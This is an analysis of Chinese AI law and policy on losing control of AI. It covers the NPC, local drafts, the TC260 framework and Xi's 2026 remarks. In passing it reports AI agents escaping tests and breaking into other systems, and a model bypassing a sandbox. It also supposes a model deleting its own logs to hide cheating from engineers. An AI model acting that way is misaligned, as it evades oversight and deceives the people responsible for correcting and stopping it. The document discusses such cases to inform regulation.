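Its most unusual clause covers what it calls general AI, meaning AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in several fields. Many current chatbots would qualify. Developers would have to use "value alignment" and other techniques to make such a system trustworthy, assess it regularly and send regulators the results. Unlike most Chinese rules on AI content, the clause deals directly with the goals a model pursues. But researchers have no agreed test for alignment, so a regulator could much more easily check whether a company had tried to align its model than whether it had succeeded.

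#### An escape from an internal test

Suppose an unreleased model escapes during its developer's tests and breaks into another company's computers. Under the CASS draft, the developer must deal with the problem at once and notify the model's providers, who then report to the government. An unreleased model may have no provider, so arguably nobody has to make the report. A regulator that learned of the escape another way could order the developer to stop its tests if it thought they might cause harm, which is a much lower threshold than the "imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act.

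The 2024 draft also puts the reporting duty on developers, so the duty applies even when there is no provider. However, it exempts "AI scientific research activities" without defining them, and the company would surely argue that testing a new model is research. Officials might dispute this, but only if they learned about the test.

The 2024 draft also exempts free and open-source AI. That makes sense for a student who publishes a small program, but a company could avoid the whole law by releasing a very capable model for free. To deal seriously with loss of control, the draft would need to limit both this exemption and the one for research. The research exemption could end when a test affects outside systems, and the open-source exemption could exclude the most capable models.

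The 2024 draft promotes "independent controllability" (自主可控) in key technologies, but this is a common phrase for not having to depend on foreign suppliers and doesn't concern the ability to stop a machine.

### What delegates asked for

NPC delegates have proposed an AI law several times. In 2024 Fang Yan and other delegates submitted a bill that emphasised protecting state secrets and preventing espionage with AI, both of which concern what people might do with the technology.

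Changhao (2025), in *February 2025*, reports that the NPC's education and science committee, replying to the bill, said the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting and that a "framework draft" already existed. The committee was also doing its own research and promised to urge the drafters to hurry. Drafting had therefore begun before the State Council took the AI law off its list in May 2025, so the government did not drop the law simply for lack of a text.

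The promise to press for faster work was fairly encouraging by these committees' standards. When delegates proposed a law on drones and other low-flying aircraft in 2025, Changhao found that regulators agreed in principle but suggested it was too early for a comprehensive statute. The committee responsible agreed and, as usual, recommended further study. On AI, the legislature seems to have been readier to proceed than the ministries, but it left the drafting to them and had to wait. When delegates asked again in 2025, the committees had nothing new to report.

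### Provincial and city regulations

Local people's congresses have been more active than the National People's Congress. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local regulations on the AI industry in 2022. A second round followed in 2026, which the news magazine Outlook Weekly surveyed in mid-October.

| Place | Stage in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guangzhou | Third review expected soon |
| Jiangsu province, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Xiamen | First review begun; second review to follow |
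| Hangzhou, Guangdong province | Public comment held; first review expected soon |

#### Why the titles promise promotion

All of these drafts have "promotion" of the AI industry or AI development in their titles. Wen Yuheng, of China University of Political Science and Law, told Outlook Weekly that the 2022 regulations came before the public had heard of large AI models, when legislators mainly wanted to help a young industry grow. The new drafts keep the word "promotion" although they contain firmer safety rules.

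The label is also accurate, because much of what they offer is help. Depending on the place, companies would get computing power, public data, investment funds, and lists of government tasks they could supply AI for. Several drafts also support one-person companies. Cities compete for these businesses, and a local government can offer money and test sites much more easily than judge whether a frontier model is deceptive.

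Hangzhou had already passed a regulation to promote humanoid and other "embodied" robots, in force since 1 May 2026. The city had more than 700 companies in the industry when work on the regulation began. According to 聯合新聞網, it asked firms such as the robot maker Unitree for comments and reportedly adopted their suggestions. The regulation has a chapter on safety management, but Hangzhou depends on the industry for growth, which gives it a reason to regulate gently.

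#### The safety duties

Most of the safety duties in the new drafts repeat national requirements, such as safety assessments, ethics reviews, algorithm filing and labels on AI content. The Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou drafts would require providers of generative AI to prevent illegal output and set up emergency procedures. The drafts also set rules according to the risk of each use of AI, with an assessment beforehand for high-risk uses, and disclosure beforehand and checks afterwards for lower-risk ones. Hangzhou and Nanjing would let companies test new technologies of uncertain risk within set limits.

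Some clauses go beyond the national rules. In Jiangsu, providers would have to explain an algorithm's decisions about health care, finance, justice or public administration in plain terms to the people affected. Hangzhou would require providers to assess how explainable their algorithms are and to tell users about the algorithms' limits. Hangzhou officials would have to record the whole process when AI helped the city government make a decision. Hangzhou's draft also targets employers who use AI as a pretext for dismissing staff.

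The Chinese state magazine Outlook Weekly presents the explanation duties as a way of keeping AI under human control. It says that untrustworthy behaviour by agents during training, which the industry had recently disclosed, made this more urgent, but it does not name a company. Few official explanations of AI rules mention such incidents.

But the link is weak in practice. An explanation can help a patient challenge an algorithm's refusal of treatment. Explanations given on request after a test would not help an engineer discover that an agent has been deleting its own logs, which requires monitoring during the test. The duties that Outlook Weekly describes do not include having a working off switch or reporting to the government when a model escapes.

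Local drafters could add both, at least for companies in their area. Zhang told the magazine that the local regulations were preparing the way for national law, and a trial of incident reporting in Hangzhou would give national legislators a more useful example than another list of industrial subsidies. A local trial would not be enough, because a model that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou could be running on a server in Guangdong a few seconds later. The experts and local officials whom Outlook Weekly interviewed accepted that liability and cross-regional problems need national rules.

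## What China's leadership says, and whether the NPC follows it

China's leaders have addressed keeping AI under control more clearly than any Chinese law does. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control, but the NPC's only article on AI, in the Cybersecurity Law, does not mention control. Because the NPC works under the Party, this gap could mean that the NPC is late to act, or only that the Party has not told it to.

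### What the leaders have said

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that has traditionally announced major economic reforms. Its decision included a line on AI in a passage on public security, alongside food safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translates the line as a plan for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", while Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) has an "AI security supervision system". Both translations are reasonable because 安全 means both safety and security, so the line alone does not show whether the leaders were worried about accidents, hackers or systems that resist control. The system may take years, since ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* gives 2029 as the deadline for the decision's 300 reform measures.

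Xi said more on 25 April 2025, at the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports him saying that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for faster work on laws and regulations, and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. The aim was to make AI "safe, reliable and controllable", in the official English of China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Most of the speech was about developing the technology, including chips, software, data and talent.

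The 15th Five-Year Plan, which went to the NPC in March 2026, repeats much of this. According to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the plan calls for "full AI lifecycle risk management", again with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The previous plan mentioned AI safety technology only briefly. But the new plan's only specific examples of risk are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", all of which can happen while people have full control of the AI system. The plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", which would be a good reason to discuss how people will control more general systems.

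The draft the NPC received also said the government should more clearly define the rights and responsibilities of AI developers, operators and users, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*. Defining them is closer to a task for legislators, though this part of the draft doesn't specify what the responsibilities should be.

Two officials were more specific during the same March meetings. The industry minister said that AI must "remain under the control of people". Miao Wei, a former industry minister who now sits on the national advisory body, asked for several departments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and hold regular drills. China's national emergency plan already mentions AI, but a drill would show whether officials and companies could stop a system in time.

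#### Xi's speech in July 2026

On 17 July 2026, Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time (ul Khaliq, 2026, *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows*). His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), includes his clearest remarks on uncontrollable AI. He called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

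The speech was not a response to the escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company announced only four days later.

The speech was also partly diplomacy. Xi was addressing foreign delegations and promoting China's new international AI organisation, and he criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far. A speech to that audience is weaker evidence of a planned law than an instruction to Chinese ministries would be. Still, the state broadcaster CCTV used the sentence about human control as the headline for its domestic video, so officials in China almost certainly saw it.

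#### After the agent incidents

Later statements were less direct. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a mid-September Reuters report in The Straits Times, includes several. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. On 13 September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

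Chen's warning, as Reuters reports it, is about what foreign models could do to Chinese systems. But in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. None of the officials quoted in the Reuters report mentions that case, although it would be more useful to Chinese regulators, who can inspect Moonshot.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

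The most explicit official account of loss of control comes from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes standards under the CAC. Its first AI Safety Governance Framework, published on 9 September 2024, divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use.

At the end of a long list, the framework says it cannot rule out AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and then competing with humans for control. These abilities are quite different, and the danger does not depend on all of them. OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems, whether or not they were self-aware. Including self-awareness may make the whole scenario look more remote than it is.

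The framework also says that developers cannot easily explain what happens inside a model, so they may struggle to trace a fault and correct it quickly. Developers already face this difficulty, and being unable to correct a system is part of losing control of it.

The CAC released an expanded edition in September 2025. According to The Straits Times, the new edition added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence before AI acquires resources and seeks power. Such a leap would be a serious problem for regulators who rely on tests of earlier models, because those tests might give little warning. The new edition also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its principles. The principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to a later expert commentary on the CAC's website.

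#### Why the framework does not bind anyone

The *AI Safety Governance Framework* is guidance from TC260, a standards committee, and has no legal force of its own. A company that ignores it may displease the regulator but does not thereby break a law, a State Council regulation or a departmental rule. Version 1.0 says that developers, service providers and users should all take responsibility for safety, but an official could not fine a company on the basis of that statement. China Media Project describes the document as a roadmap, or even a wishlist.

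But guidance can become binding later. The 2024 framework called for standards and regulations on visible and hidden labels for AI output, and about a year later, by September 2025, the CAC and its partners had a binding rule on both. Labels were an easier subject because the CAC had regulated them before and an inspector can check whether a video has one. Nobody has an equally simple way to check whether a model would resist being shut down.

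The nearest equivalent for loss of control is a set of guidelines on AI agents that the CAC issued with other bodies in May 2026. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are supposed to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should have the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines cover agents that perform tasks, which the CAC's rule on AI companions largely leaves out.

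Reuters describes these as requirements, but guidelines normally rank below departmental rules, and a duty to "improve" an ability is hard to enforce without a minimum standard. A month earlier, the CAC removed the words "loss of control" from the final text of its companion rule, which does carry fines.

### Three meanings of control

Chinese officials use similar words for three different aims, and English reports often merge them.

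- **Control by the state.** Xi told the Politburo that China needed "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) AI hardware and software, the usual phrase for independence from foreign suppliers. Officials also want control over what AI tells the public.
- **Security against attackers.** A secure system keeps intruders out and is hard to misuse. Chen's warning about American models belongs here.
- **Human control.** People can direct, correct and stop the system, even if it is pursuing some other goal.

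A model could meet the first two aims and fail the third. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on Chinese chips, blocks all content the government prohibits and keeps hackers out of its servers. During a test, the model deletes part of its own log to hide that it cheated. The model is under the state's control in terms of suppliers and content, and it is secure against outsiders, but it has deceived its own engineers.

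The table sorts the main statements by the kind of control they most plausibly concern. The English wording comes from official or published translations.

| Date | Source | Wording or main point | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | "AI safety supervision and regulation system" | Unclear |
| September 2024 | First framework | AI might "compete with humans for control" | Human control |
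| 25 April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | "Safe, reliable and controllable" | Could include all three |
| September 2025 | Second framework | "Preventing loss of control" | Human control |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "Full AI lifecycle risk management" | Unclear; its examples concern misuse and privacy |
| March 2026 | Industry minister | "Remain under the control of people" | Human control |
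| May 2026 | Guidelines on agents | "Operational loss of control" | Human control, among other risks |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | "Always under human control" | Human control |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin | American models could endanger infrastructure | Security against attackers |

Human control appears more often from 2025 onwards, and at a higher level. But the texts with the most authority over Chinese officials, the plenum decision and the Five-Year Plan, are also among the vaguest. Not every use of "controllable" is evidence that Beijing fears a rogue AI, but the framework describes that danger too specifically for the word to always be about censorship or chips.

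### From a Party priority to a law

Cross-border corruption, which appeared in the same plenum decision as AI, shows how a Party priority can become a law.

| Stage | Cross-border corruption | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum, July 2024 | Calls for legislation | Calls for a supervision system |
| Standing Committee's report, March 2026 | Plans to legislate | Plans more research on legislation |
| Early December 2026 | Law passed in November | No official draft published |

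*Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reports both of the March plans. The plenum decision also promised an environmental code, and Zhao told the NPC in March 2026 that the draft had been through several reviews and was ready for the full session. When the Party asked for a particular law, the legislature produced one or came close within two and a half years. For AI, the plenum asked only for a supervision system, which ministries could build largely through their own rules.

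Xi asked for AI laws in April 2025. Nineteen days later, the State Council published an annual plan that no longer listed a draft AI law. The omission probably wasn't defiance. Xi had asked for "relevant laws and regulations" together with policies, standards and ethical rules, and several narrow texts could satisfy that request. The plan may also have been nearly finished when he spoke.

AI legislation has therefore stalled between the general call for laws and the naming of a particular bill. The premier's March 2026 work report was the first to call for better AI governance, and the planning agency's report called for progress on AI legislation. Neither report moved a law to the next stage, but a Party instruction to submit one by a certain date probably would.

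#### The part that reached a statute

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, in Cowhig's translation, reads like a short version of Xi's April speech, which had covered nearly all the tasks the article gives the state.

The legislature followed Xi on supporting and monitoring AI, but the article does not mention emergency response or the aim of making AI controllable, which are his points most relevant to an escaped system. The committee that wrote the article may have thought they belonged in a later law, or that a cybersecurity statute was the wrong place for them.

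### The case that the NPC is behind

The State Council's side is ahead of the NPC on all four measures used for Congress. The CAC's standards committee described the risk of losing control of AI in September 2024, nearly 16 months before the first statutory article on AI took effect, and that article doesn't mention the risk. The CAC has also published draft rules for companies, but the NPC hasn't published a draft law on advanced AI.

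The executive is only slightly ahead of the NPC in imposing binding duties, mainly because of the emergency clause in the companion rule. No statute contains even a clause like that for AI in general.

The executive also gets more information, through the safety assessments that companies have to submit. The Standing Committee can ask questions too. According to Zhao, in 2025 it heard 22 work reports, held two special inquiries and inspected how officials were carrying out five laws, on trade unions, food safety, forests, recycling and energy conservation. He did not list AI safety among the subjects of the reports and inquiries either, though one report, on new productive forces, could have touched on AI.

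Zhi Zhenfeng's case for gaining experience before passing a statute is also a defence of the NPC. But it is weak when applied to the basic duties of reporting an escape and keeping a working means of shutdown, because officials do not need years of experience to know they would want both.

### The case that the question fits China badly

Zhao's report describes people's congresses as "political institutions that consciously uphold the Party's leadership". A US senator, by contrast, can publish a bill that the president dislikes, and several have. Calling the NPC late assumes that it could have acted earlier on its own, but the lack of a Chinese AI law mostly shows that the Party has not yet decided it wants one, or has not settled what should be in it.

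On this view, Xi's words and the NPC's statutes are better understood as an early and a late stage of the same process, so it makes little sense to ask whether the NPC is ahead of the Party. If the Standing Committee had passed a strict law on human control in 2025, outsiders would rightly have assumed that the leadership had approved it. The plenum set a deadline of 2029, so nothing is overdue yet by the Party's own timetable.

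This argument is right about the Party, but it goes too far if it also excuses the NPC from comparison with the State Council. The Standing Committee hears reports from the State Council and can annul its regulations. It also has some room to change drafts, as it did when it added Article 20 to one that had left AI out. It could have included a sentence on human control, which would only have repeated what the regulator's framework already said. The NPC has therefore done a little less on AI than its political position allows, though most of the delay probably comes from the Party leadership.

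### Do delegates and local legislatures act independently?

NPC delegates have pressed for an AI law several times, and delegates' proposals do sometimes lead to legislation. Zhao reported that the 269 proposals submitted in 2025 covered 27 legislative projects that had been passed or submitted for review, and another 50 that were in a legislative plan. But many of those projects may have been under way already, in which case the delegates were supporting official priorities more than setting them. The Standing Committee also says it helps delegates write "politically sound" proposals.

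The proposals of March 2026 show little independent pressure to address loss of control. Zong Qiang, an NPC delegate from China Telecom, wanted dedicated legislation, but his concerns were malicious code and fraud using fake voices. Qi Xiangdong, who warned that AI could escape human control, sits on the advisory body, which cannot pass laws. He also chairs a cybersecurity company and recommended using more AI in cyber defence, a remedy in which he has a commercial interest. Nick Chan, an NPC delegate and lawyer from Hong Kong, wanted AI legislation to provide consistent standards and thought courts had been right not to restrict the technology too much.

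Local legislatures have produced more text, but much of it restates national rules, and the executive does some of the drafting. Hangzhou and Guangdong, for example, put their drafts out for public comment before the local people's congresses had begun to review them. Outlook Weekly quotes an official from Hangzhou's planning agency, rather than a legislator, to explain several of the city's provisions. The magazine describes the drafts as experiments within limits set by national law. The drafts are good evidence that the central government allows local experiments, but much weaker evidence that legislators are acting on their own.

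Shenzhen's people's congress has done something closer to independent oversight. When it inspected how the city was carrying out its 2022 AI regulation, it found that officials were sometimes better at announcing uses for AI than at putting them into practice. It recommended changes, and the city included them in later policies. That inspection was about promoting the industry, but a similar one could check whether local developers can shut down their most capable models. Shenzhen would not have to wait for a national AI law to do this.
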